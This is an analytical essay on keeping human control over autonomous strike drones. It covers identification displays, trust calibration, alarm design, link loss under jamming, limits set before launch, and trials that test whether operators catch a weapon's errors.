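A better display enlarges the picture inside the box and shows it next to reference pictures of a military truck and a bus from the same angle. The operator may now notice a row of windows. A strip below the picture shows that the software labelled the vehicle "bus" for 40 seconds, until it passed behind some trees, and "military truck" ever since. That could mean the view has changed or the track has jumped to another vehicle. A line on the map shows where the vehicle has been, including three half-minute pauses, each at a bus stop.

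The stops are strong evidence because they don't depend on how the vehicle looks. The rule for combining a new clue with an earlier opinion is

*new odds of a military truck = old odds × (chance of the clue if it is a military truck ÷ chance of the clue if it is a bus)*

Suppose the operator starts out thinking the vehicle is equally likely to be a military truck or a bus, so the odds are 1 to 1. If 60% of buses but only 1% of military trucks would make three such stops, the odds that it is a military truck become 0.01 ÷ 0.6, or 1 to 60, which is a probability below 2%. She shouldn't then multiply in the software's 91%, because that score is part of the reason the vehicle was on her screen.

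#### Four reasons for doubt

A single percentage also doesn't show why an identification is doubtful. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, separates four problems in combining evidence about a target. Each calls for a different response from the operator.

| Problem | Example on the road | What would help |
|---|---|---|
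| The evidence is imprecise | A blurred shape fits a military truck or a civilian lorry | A closer view or another angle |
| It may belong to another object | A military radio signal comes from the truck or from the bus beside it | Waiting until the two separate |
| Sources conflict | The colour camera indicates a bus, the thermal camera a truck | Asking which camera suits the conditions |
| The type is unforeseen | The vehicle isn't on the software's list | A person's own identification |

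The paper's mathematics lets a source leave part of its belief undecided. Suppose the thermal camera's software assigns 0.7 to "truck" and leaves 0.3 undecided, while the colour camera's assigns 0.6 to "bus" and leaves 0.4 undecided. Multiplying each pair gives 0.28 for "truck" (0.7 × 0.4), 0.18 for "bus" (0.3 × 0.6), 0.12 for "undecided" (0.3 × 0.4) and 0.42 for contradiction (0.7 × 0.6). A program that dropped the contradiction and rescaled the rest would report "truck 48%, bus 31%". It would be more useful to show the operator the 0.42, which means that the cameras disagree or that the vehicle is a type neither program can recognise.

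### What the operator knows and what the weapon shows

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels, which Puscas lists as perception, comprehension and projection. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory later turned these levels into requirements for machines. In their model, a transparent machine shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. Here are both models applied to the bus.

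| Level | What the operator needs to grasp | What the display needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large vehicle is on the road, with people near it | The drone is tracking this vehicle, has labelled it "military truck" and is about to attack |
| 2 | It is a bus picking up passengers | The label rests on the outline and a hot patch on the roof |
| 3 | In 80 seconds it will be near the next stop | The drone will hit it in 80 seconds, about 1.1 kilometres further on, give or take 200 metres |

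A display can meet all of Chen's requirements and still mislead the operator. It may accurately describe the drone's plan and reasons while the drone is about to attack a bus. The operator needs raw or independent imagery to compare the right-hand column, which describes the machine, with the middle column, which describes the road.

### The altitude of Iran Air Flight 655

The *Vincennes* case shows that a correct reading inside the system isn't enough. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

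The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could check the crew's accounts against the ship's recordings. The recordings showed the airliner in its assigned air corridor, transmitting a civilian identification code and climbing continuously from take-off until the missiles hit. Meanwhile, members of the crew were reporting an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. An operator had reported briefly seeing a military code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that after this report one of the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, and called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat.

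The display made the mistake easier to make. Altitude appeared as a number on small readouts, not on the large screens in front of the captain. Nothing showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next during a gun battle. An upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol would have let several people see that it was climbing, which was the most important fact. In tests of other naval displays, putting more of the relevant information inside the symbols improved response times by 40% to 60%.

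Puscas also blames the poor display, along with overconfidence in Aegis, the ship's combat system. Overconfidence doesn't fit the investigation well, because a crew that trusted the altitude Aegis had recorded would have had a good reason to hold fire. The crew relied on one another's reports, which the display made hard to check.

An arrow might not have been enough, because people who expect an enemy need less evidence to see one. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and met soldiers. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile soldiers but weren't significantly better at recognising the real ones, and they mistook friendly or neutral soldiers for enemies marginally more often. A display for a tense crew should therefore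 make evidence against an attack as prominent as evidence for it.

### How far to trust an identification

The same Canadian project studied a device that identifies friendly soldiers. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet responds. If there is no response, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose transponder is broken. How much weight the soldier should give a missing response depends on how often the person has turned out to be an enemy in such cases.

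Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, whose work Bryant summarises, used signal detection theory to measure whether people got this right. Besides d′, the theory gives the ideal amount of evidence to demand before firing:

*threshold = (chance of a non-enemy ÷ chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a non-enemy ÷ cost of missing an enemy)*

The soldier should compare how likely an enemy and a non-enemy would each be to produce what he sees, and fire only if the ratio of the first to the second meets a threshold. In an invented case where 80% of people who don't answer are enemies and both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If only 60% are enemies, it is 0.67. If shooting a non-enemy is ten times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the thresholds become 2.5 and 6.7. A soldier who acts as if the threshold were lower than this is giving too much weight to the lack of an answer.

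In the first experiment, participants struggled to estimate how reliable the device was. Those who thought it reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief in its reliability was not closely related to reliance. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, both trust and reliance became more appropriate. In a second experiment, changing how the device was activated and how it gave its answer affected trust but generally not reliance.

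Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways to display reliability. In one design, a graphic broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, which helped participants tell friends from enemies. Reliance was more appropriate when the display combined reliability and identity in one symbol than when it showed them separately. This seems sensible, because a soldier in a hurry may look at the identity symbol and miss the one for reliability.

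All this assumes that somebody knows the true reliability. If conditions have just changed, displaying an old figure clearly would only spread the error.

#### Reliability that changes with the view

An operator who knows only a system's average accuracy can't tell when to trust it. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from software. Its advice was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, for an average of 50% over all 96 images. Conveying the certainty of the advice through tone of voice helped the students match their trust to the software's performance, but giving the software a human-like face didn't.

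A display can also show facts that predict failure and leave the judgement to the operator. The interface in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* showed how old the data were and how many sensors had detected the objective. The automated assistant was correct in 70% of trials. It pointed to the wrong place whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from one sensor, and only then, so anyone who worked out this rule could predict every failure.

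No real weapon comes with such a perfect rule, but the age of the data and the number of sensors are easy to show. Age matters on much shorter timescales, too. In a simulation of infantry combat, a map of friendly positions was far less useful when its updates arrived ten seconds late. Telling people about the delay didn't help, presumably because they still couldn't tell where their friends had gone in those ten seconds.

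#### Boxes that bias the eye

If detection software mostly finds enemies, a box around an object suggests an enemy even without a label. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated people with the help of software that was more likely to detect one side than the other. Hollands told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. He also said that participants detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias.

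An honest description of the software made people follow the software more, which is reasonable as long as the description remains accurate. But if the software starts drawing boxes around a new kind of civilian vehicle, the same habit will lead operators to read those boxes as evidence of an enemy.

Boxes may also draw attention away from everything outside them. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), people searched complex scenes with cues from a head-mounted display, and the cues were occasionally wrong. As the title suggests, the cues supported fast, accurate search but were sometimes too compelling. A supervisor looking for a pedestrian the software has missed should be able to turn the boxes off with one button, and it might be better still if she saw the plain picture first.

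A clear view matters even with an identification aid. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* reports an experiment in which twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles with an identification device that was either 100% or 60% reliable. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, and how much they could see made a significant difference.

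### When explanations make things worse

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested whether explaining automated advice more fully improves decisions. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions. Software recommended a plan and was reliable in either 65% or 90% of trials, but participants were told only that it was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. A fuller display of the reasons behind the advice led to faster and more accurate decisions. It also stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable software, but it didn't stop them from accepting bad advice from the more reliable software.

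The second failing is the dangerous one for a weapon. Makers will presumably field a weapon only if it is usually right, at least in tests, and the supervisor's job is to catch its errors.

Other results conflict, including several reviewed in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust in conditionally automated driving systems*. In a target-recognition task, the most transparent assistant produced the best performance when it was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable, which suggests complacency. In a study of a car's collision-avoidance system, extra spoken messages cancelled out the benefit of high reliability because drivers had too much to take in. Another study found that transparency reduced the harm done by an unreliable system.

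This may be partly because some explanations let the operator check more than others. "I classified this as a truck because of its outline" sounds convincing but gives her no new evidence. If the display shows the outline next to that of a bus, she can compare the two and disagree. The experiments weren't designed to separate these two effects, so this is only a plausible interpretation of the results.

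Messages also take time to answer. In a study of robots that reported their status to soldiers, the Army Research Laboratory (2018) found that the longer people took to respond to a visual report, the higher they rated their workload. How often they expected updates depended on how hard their main task was. Reports sent at a fixed rate will therefore be too frequent at some moments and not frequent enough at others.

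### UNIDIR's findings on interfaces

Puscas's report for UNIDIR treats the interface as one part of human control, which works only with a usable design and a trained operator. Diplomats and armed forces ask for interfaces that are "readily understandable", but the report warns that designers can meet that request by hiding complexity the operator needs to know about. Many of the engineers Puscas cites think that screen design alone can't make complicated weapons manageable.

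The report recommends starting from the operator's task rather than from what interests the engineers. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", choosing where it pointed, and had little interest in controlling the aircraft's roll or pitch. Similar camera control would help a perception monitor, who wants a second look at a lorry whose identification is in doubt without having to pilot anything.

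Puscas also wants the interface to show which mode the automation is in, where its limits are, and how to move to manual control. Research on partly automated cars has linked crashes to drivers who thought their car was handling more than it was. If a weapon continues to learn after its crew has finished training, the crew's understanding of it goes out of date, so the display has to show what has changed. Some designers propose that the software prompt the operator with messages such as "I need input" or "I do not know". These prompts are useful, but they won't appear when the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

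The report is sceptical of explanations. They can reinforce an operator's mistaken idea of how the system works, convince operators that the system is right when they should be checking it, or overload them in combat. Many of the available explanation tools make sense only to machine-learning specialists. Puscas asks what an operator is supposed to do with "87% probability" that something is a legitimate target, and whether "13% uncertainty" would lead to the same decision. Even if an explanation were perfect, the operator who had read it might take the whole blame for an error.

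The report recommends that diplomats state more clearly what they expect of future interfaces. It doesn't test a display or say how much time an operator should get to read one. Its evidence comes from published research and expert interviews, so it is better at identifying problems than at showing which designs solve them.

### Why people stop answering alarms

Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on when it is silent). Experiments have generally found that missed faults reduce reliance and false alarms reduce compliance. In some experiments, false alarms also reduced reliance, because people stopped trusting the system altogether.

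Operators can reasonably learn from experience to ignore alarms. The monitor in the earlier example raised 260 alarms over 1,000 images, and only 80 (31%) were correct. Suppose the operator can't tell correct alarms from false ones and acts on 31% of them, a pattern known as probability matching. She will act on about 25 of the 80 correct alarms, so although the software detects 80% of the misread images, she and the software together deal with only about 25%.

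Making the alarm more sensitive can then reduce the number of misread images the operator deals with. If the engineers lower the threshold until the same monitor catches 95 of the 100 misread images, it will also raise about 436 false alarms (assuming bell-shaped scores, as for d′). Only 18% of alarms will then be correct. If the operator acts on only that share of them, she will deal with 17 misread images, fewer than before.

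One remedy is to let the alarm suspend attacks by itself and have the operator decide whether to resume. All 80 correct alarms then suspend attacks, but so do the 180 false ones. Showing the evidence in the alarm also helps, because the operator can check a message like "Thermal camera: no new image for 40 seconds" at a glance. Repeated alarms with the same cause should appear as one item with a count. This saves her time, and the count may reveal a common fault.

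Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests reporting at a pace that suits people. A vehicle's log would compress uneventful hours and highlight changes, such as a lost sensor or surroundings that differ from what the system predicted. Devitt's example is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed ocean patrol vessel. The same approach would suit a drone on a long patrol, provided that the operator can still open the full record. Without it, the operator would depend on the software's classification of what is uneventful, and a bus that the software had confidently misidentified would look like a normal part of the journey.

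### Controls that show whether the weapon obeyed

An operator who suspects a fault needs more choices than "continue" and "destroy". She should also see evidence that the weapon has carried out each command.

| Command | What the weapon does | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Keeps watching but attacks nothing | It reports that attacks are disabled, and any drone on its final run turns away |
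| Exclude an area | Attacks nothing inside a boundary | It sends back the boundary it has stored, and the map shows it |
| Exclude a target class | Attacks nothing with that label | Pending attacks on that class disappear from the list |
| Demand approval | Holds each attack until a person authorises it | The next nomination appears and waits |
| Recall | Flies to a holding point or returns | Its track on the map, if possible from another sensor |
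| Stop | Ends the mission, makes the warhead safe and comes down in a place chosen beforehand | The warhead's status and the drone's final position |

The display should show whether a command has been sent, received by the drone, or carried out. If the screen changes to "paused" as soon as the operator clicks, it confirms only the click. If no confirmation arrives from the drone within a couple of seconds, the display should show it as still attacking, so that the operator can try again or warn people on the ground. Puscas notes that US policy has called for "traceable feedback on system status" since 2012.

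An order to exclude a target class applies to the software's labels, so if the software has labelled a bus "military truck", forbidding attacks on buses won't protect it. The operator has to exclude "military truck" instead, and the display should show her which vehicles on the screen the order would cover before she sends it. Excluding an area doesn't depend on recognition, but it does depend on the drone locating itself accurately.

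The pause is the most valuable of these commands because a supervisor can use it on suspicion alone. With the delays assumed earlier, she needed 30 seconds to stop a drone that would hit its target in 20. If she can pause first and investigate afterwards, she saves the 15 seconds of investigation and stops the drone with 5 seconds to spare. One button that pauses every drone helps even more. When five drones selected targets 2 kilometres away at the same moment, she could stop only three one by one, but a group pause would stop all five after 15 seconds.

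Pausing should be easy for anyone on the crew, but resuming should require a deliberate second step, in which the display shows what the fault was and whether it is still there. Any command whose effect depends on the weapon's mode needs the same care. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, a warning on the Patriot launcher's control that the launcher would fire at once in automatic mode might have saved the pilot.

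## Limits set before launch and operation without a link

An operator can pause a drone only if her command reaches it. If the link fails, a weapon that needs approval can't start a new attack, but one subject only to a veto or perception monitoring can carry on attacking. Only the limits that people set before launch then constrain it.

### How a link fails

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can't pick out its operator's signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer compares this to drowning out a song with a louder speaker. His unit also spoofs drones by sending them false commands in their operators' names. For a time, the unit could make Russian drones disconnect from their controllers and fall. A weapon that accepts commands by radio therefore needs a way to check who sent them.

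Links can also fail without enemy interference. Signals weaken with distance, and hills block them. The Hornet, a strike drone in Ukrainian service, can lose its Starlink satellite connection in a sharp turn or a steep dive, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A dive is often the last moment when anyone could stop an attack. Even a working link adds a delay of milliseconds to minutes, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC.

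Crews sometimes switch off a drone's transmitter because an enemy can locate the drone by the signals it sends. The drone can still receive an order to stop, but the operator gets no picture to base that order on and no confirmation that it arrived.

### What fits through a weak link

Suppose interference cuts the link to 20 kilobits a second. The sizes below are assumptions, since real ones vary with resolution and compression. The last column covers the 80 seconds the drone from the earlier examples takes to fly 2 kilometres to its target.

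| What the drone sends | Assumed size | Time to send one | What arrives in 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second of video | 2,000 kilobits | 100 s | 0.8 seconds of video |
| Still image of the whole scene | 800 kilobits | 40 s | 2 images |
| Cropped picture of one vehicle | 40 kilobits | 2 s | 40 pictures |
| Text track: label, score, position, speed | 0.4 kilobits | 0.02 s | 4,000 updates |

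The link can carry 4,000 updates that read "military truck, 91%", but none of them helps the operator judge whether the vehicle is a truck. Cropped pictures let her check the label. However, the software chooses what to crop, so a pedestrian it has missed can appear only in the two images of the whole scene. Each of those images is 40 seconds old by the time it has fully arrived, and a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 560 metres in that time.

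An approver on such a link might do best with one whole image and 20 crops. A perception monitor needs whole images more, and two provide little evidence.

### Jamming and onboard autonomy in Ukraine

Engineers on both sides of the war have responded to jamming by moving tasks that used to need a signal, such as navigation, on board the drone. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's Geran attack drones now navigate by stored map imagery, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that jamming over Kyiv stops drones guided by GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city. A drone that is autonomous in this sense can still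 fly to a target that a person chose.

Another is the final approach, where jamming has encouraged the use of the terminal guidance described earlier, as Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that these drones aren't yet fully autonomous weapons because operators still choose the targets.

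The reporting supports the claim that jamming encourages autonomy in navigation and homing, but it adds little to the thin evidence that machines are choosing targets. A representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told the same outlet that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones, which would remain an incentive even if links could not be jammed.

### What the weapon does when the link drops

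Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses its link. According to Laichter and Moroziuk, some jammed drones fly on and others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The Ukrainian officer's unit keeps the drones that turn back circling until they run out of fuel by switching its jammer on and off.

If a drone must call off its attack when it loses its link, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. This gives commanders a reason to prefer drones that attack regardless, but then a jammer, or a hill that blocks the signal, can remove the human supervisor. Under US policy, as Deveraux describes it, a weapon that needs new guidance and can't reach an operator must destroy itself or return to base. He notes that this is an extra burden for units with poor communications.

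As a compromise, the drone could lose permission to start new attacks after, say, 30 seconds without contact, but continue along its planned route and regain permission when contact returns. Jamming would then prevent new attacks for a while but wouldn't trap the drone. The drone still couldn't start attacks wherever the enemy can jam continuously, and a commander whose position is about to fall may not accept that.

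### What a commander can limit

Boulanin and colleagues divide the means of human control into controls on the weapon, controls on its environment and controls through human–machine interaction. The table applies these categories to the example road and adds what each limit depends on once the link is lost.

| Control | Limit | What it depends on without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Target type, such as tracked vehicles only | Correct classification |
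| Weapon | Area, such as one stretch of road | Accurate navigation |
| Weapon | Duration, such as 20 minutes | A clock |
| Weapon | Number of attacks, such as three | A counter, or the number of munitions on board |
| Weapon | Conditions for aborting or self-deactivating | Software that recognises the condition |
| Environment | No civilians present | People on the spot who keep them out |
| Human–machine interaction | Supervision and intervention | Doesn't work |

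Limits on duration and number are the most dependable, because they hold even if the weapon misidentifies everything it detects. In changed conditions on the example road, 98 of the weapon's 117 flags are wrong. With a limit of three attacks, it would make about 2.5 wrongful attacks on average instead of 98. The error rate is just as high, but far fewer people die. Each drone keeps its own count, so ten drones could make 30 attacks unless they share a total by radio.

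A limit on target type works best if it excludes every kind of vehicle that civilians also drive. Deveraux suggests that US policy could forbid attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. This ban would have protected the refrigerated lorries on the example road even though the software mistook them for military trucks, because attacks on those trucks would also be forbidden. He thinks allowing attacks only on easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, would make the weapons less useful.

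An area limit fails if the drone mistakes its position, which an enemy can cause by faking satellite signals. The drone can check its position by comparing the ground with stored images, as the Gerans do. The simplest abort conditions are again the safest. A drone can detect by itself that a camera has failed or that it has flagged six vehicles out of 50, but a rule such as "abort if civilians are near" depends on the software that may have missed the civilians.

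Commanders can also control the environment. At sea and in the air they can declare and enforce an exclusion zone, and on land they can put up barriers and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues point out that fences and signs around minefields didn't do enough to protect civilians, and that a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Human–machine interaction takes more people than armies would like, even with a good link. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

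*people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer*

Ten drones with one warhead each would need 21 people, while drone makers advertise one operator for many drones.

Boulanin and colleagues found no single combination of controls that suits every situation. They think the law requires live supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. They say it might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases, where the weapon attacks only objects and the other controls give enough certainty that no protected person is at risk. By that standard, a weapon on a busy road should no longer be allowed to attack once it loses its link.

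### Halving the area and the time

The effect of tighter limits is easy to estimate if civilian traffic has a constant density, meaning that it is the same in every square kilometre and at every minute:

*expected encounters = encounters per square kilometre per hour × area × hours*

Suppose the example weapon encounters 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour. The last two columns assume that it wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles in familiar conditions and 10% in changed ones.

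| Area | Time | Encounters with civilian vehicles | Wrongful attacks, familiar conditions | Wrongful attacks, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² | 2 hours | 20 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 km² | 1 hour | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 km² | 1 hour | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Halving a weapon's operating area or operating time halves its encounters, and halving both cuts them to a quarter. If lawful targets are spread just as evenly, lawful attacks also fall to a quarter, so tighter limits reduce total harm but don't make any one attack more likely to be right.

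Real traffic is less even than this, so a commander can reduce encounters further by choosing which places and times to exclude. If 16 of the 20 encounters would happen on one main road, excluding the half of the area with the road cuts them to 4, while excluding the other half cuts them only to 16. Timing matters too, since there is less traffic in an hour before dawn than in an hour on market day. These choices can also improve accuracy if they exclude more civilians than targets.

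American decisions about real weapons have followed this logic. In 2003 the US Army fired artillery shells at Iraqi armour. The shells released submunitions that each searched a circle about 150 metres across for a vehicle to hit. Despite successful tests, the Army never fielded the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which could search a much larger area by itself. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense quoted by Deveraux, explained that leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or the mission grew.

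### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes that commanders write down their instructions in an "advance control directive", a signed document that governs a weapon while nobody can communicate with it. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. Commanders would prepare it in simulations that slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones, so that they could consider each decision at a human pace. During the mission, the weapon's software would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and keep a record for later review.

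For the example road, the core of a directive might read like this:

- Attack tracked vehicles only, on this 3-kilometre stretch, between 14:00 and 14:20, at most three times.
- Hold fire if either camera fails, if visibility drops below 1 kilometre, or after flagging six vehicles in any 50.
- After 30 seconds without contact, start no new attacks. After ten minutes, return by the northern route.

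It should also state what the commander knew and accepted, for instance that the weapon wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles in daylight tests. Devitt compares this to informed consent. She argues that the commander's agreement doesn't carry full moral responsibility if the commander was given only part of the facts.

The medical model has a poor record, as Devitt acknowledges. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is a lot of evidence that they don't improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and no conversation covers every possibility. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that people can restrict it to functions they can plan for.

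That reply is only half convincing, because the scene is the main thing that changes in war, and the enemy tries to create situations nobody planned for. A directive can address this by requiring the weapon to hold fire whenever the scene matches none of the listed scenarios. But the software has to detect the mismatch, which is the difficulty that runtime monitors face. The drones at sunset classified refrigerated lorries as an ordinary column of military trucks. Devitt claims only that an acceptable weapon should have a directive, not that having one makes any particular weapon acceptable.

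### Do earlier decisions count as human control?

In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, which doesn't speak for the organisation, McFarland argues that an autonomous weapon is a means of human control because people write its software and activate it. In McFarland's view, an army that uses one replaces a decision made during the attack with a decision process that someone specified earlier, rather than handing control to a machine.

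This is right about responsibility, since a machine can't take the blame, but it is less persuasive about control. McFarland says that the software determines the weapon's behaviour "barring malfunctions", and it isn't clear whether misperception counts as a malfunction. If mistaking a refrigerated lorry for a military truck is a malfunction, the claim leaves out the cases that supervision is meant to catch. If it isn't, "human control" includes attacks that no programmer or commander intended.

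One reader of the post doubted that programmers control a machine that keeps learning. McFarland answered that developers would have to restrict what it could learn, but left open whether they must foresee every change or only keep its behaviour within acceptable bounds. Another reader questioned whether a programmer's choice of software design amounts to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective.

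McFarland thinks meaningful control requires whatever measures will keep an operation within the law and the commander's intent, and that armies should rely on autonomy only as far as they can show that it stays within those limits. The drones at sunset would fail that test, even though people wrote their software.

Deveraux observes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times but doesn't specify what a commander should do before launching one. He wants policy to cover the certification of users, authority to release the weapons, restrictions and accountability. He argues that if trained and certified staff have planned a lawful attack, their planning should count as appropriate human judgement. His proposed checklist includes flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact.

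Deveraux is right that policy needs such a standard, especially where the enemy jams all communications. Rules about what an operator may do after activation have no effect if she can't reach the weapon, so the planning has to be good. But he assumes that the attack is lawful, and that can depend on who is beside the target when the weapon arrives.

Boulanin and colleagues therefore agree with Grounded Curiosity that earlier decisions can't replace control at the point of use. They add that a person on the scene can show mercy where the law doesn't require it. A weapon with a rule about white flags would still lack that flexibility.

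The two sides are closer than they sound. Deveraux would limit the time without contact, and Boulanin and colleagues accept some unsupervised attacks on objects. Both positions imply that a commander's knowledge of the scene goes out of date, and what matters is how quickly. If civilians turn up near a target at random, the chance that nobody has arrived since the last look is

*chance = e^(−time since the last look ÷ average time between arrivals)*

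With one arrival every two hours on average, the chance that nobody has arrived is 92% after ten minutes, 78% after half an hour and 37% after two hours. On a stretch of sea where a civilian vessel passes once every ten days, the chance is still 99% after two hours. To get the same 99% on the road, a commander would have to strike within about 72 seconds of her last look, which is less than the 80 seconds the drone needs to fly the last 2 kilometres.

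## Testing whether human supervision works

A commander who relies on an operator to catch a weapon's mistakes needs to know how often the operator would catch them. The examples so far have used invented rates, such as an approver rejecting 80% of wrong nominations, and most of the experiments on human supervision used volunteers. To measure the real rates, testers have to run the weapon, its runtime monitor and an ordinary crew together through realistic missions.

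### Why separate tests aren't enough

Suppose a runtime monitor and an operator each miss 20% of a weapon's perception errors in separate tests. If the misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both, but up to 20% could if the misses share a cause such as fog. The separate test results would be the same in either case.

The monitor also changes how the operator behaves, since its false alarms can lead her to ignore the correct ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations (CNAS, 2025).

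Information can also get lost between people. In February 2010, a US drone in the Afghan province of Uruzgan followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts watching the video told the drone's crew that there were children, but according to CNA the troops who had to decide on the attack never heard this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. A test of the analysts alone would have missed this failure, because they had noticed the children and reported them.

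Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the machine fails, detect its errors, or form a team with it that performs better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can introduce their own errors. A trial therefore has to compare the team with the machine alone and with the person alone.

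### A trial with inserted errors

Natural errors are too rare to wait for, and testers might not notice the ones the crew missed. Testers can solve both problems by inserting known errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose ten ordinary crews, rather than the manufacturer's experts, each supervise four drones with inert warheads over a training area. Each crew works five six-hour shifts, some at night. On some shifts the video arrives ten seconds late or is reduced to still images, and sometimes all four drones select targets at once. The testers insert 50 errors, an average of one per shift. Some shifts have none and others have two or three, so a crew that has just caught one can't assume there won't be another.

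The crews know that the trial includes errors, but not when they will occur or what kind they will be. If errors came every few minutes, the crews would search for them, and the trial would measure a level of alertness that nobody keeps up for weeks. The script also has to stay secret, because Hawley found that Patriot crews still made mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the expected pattern.

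| What happens | How testers produce it | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a pedestrian beside a real target | Footage on which the detector is known to fail | Hold the attack |
| It labels a bus "military truck" | A bus drives past at an angle the software misreads | Refuse or veto the attack |
| A track jumps from a truck to a bus | The two vehicles pass behind a building together | Cancel the earlier approval |
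| It mislabels every refrigerated lorry after sunset | Several such lorries join the traffic | Suspend all attacks and report the pattern |
| The monitor raises a false alarm | A harmless change in lighting | Check, then resume |
| The number of flags rises because a real convoy arrives | Military trucks drive past | Let the attacks continue |

The last two cases contain no perception error. Without them, a crew could get a perfect score by stopping everything.

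In a fair test, the detection software has to make the mistake itself, from real or recorded sensor data. Changing the label on the operator's screen would be easier, but the detector would still be working properly, so a monitor that reads its internal values would detect no error. The other sources also have to match the scene, so that if the software misidentifies a bus, a crew that checks a second camera sees a bus.

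### What to measure

An error counts as caught only if the crew acts in time. If the drone hits its target after 20 seconds and the crew vetoes the strike after 25, the error counts as missed.

Time to detection runs from when the error begins until the crew acts. An average of 15 seconds can include one crew that took five minutes, so testers should also report the slowest times. Errors that nobody noticed have no detection time, and leaving them out would make a poor crew look fast.

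For a recurring error, such as the one with the lorries, testers also count the wrongful attacks that occur before the crew stops the weapon. This caution also leads to needless stops, which let lawful targets escape.

Testers also need to know why a crew missed an error. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can monitor successfully only if the information is available, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Screen recordings and eye-tracking could help show which condition failed. If the picture of the bus never arrived, the link is at fault. If it arrived but nobody looked, the crew may have had too much to do. If the operator looked at the bus but mistook it for a truck, she needs a better picture or better training.

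These invented results compare the human-machine team with the person alone, who watches video without labels or alarms, and with the machine alone, which stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm.

| | Machine alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful attacks prevented, out of 50 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Lawful attacks blocked, out of 500 | 60 | 25 | 40 |
| d′ | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

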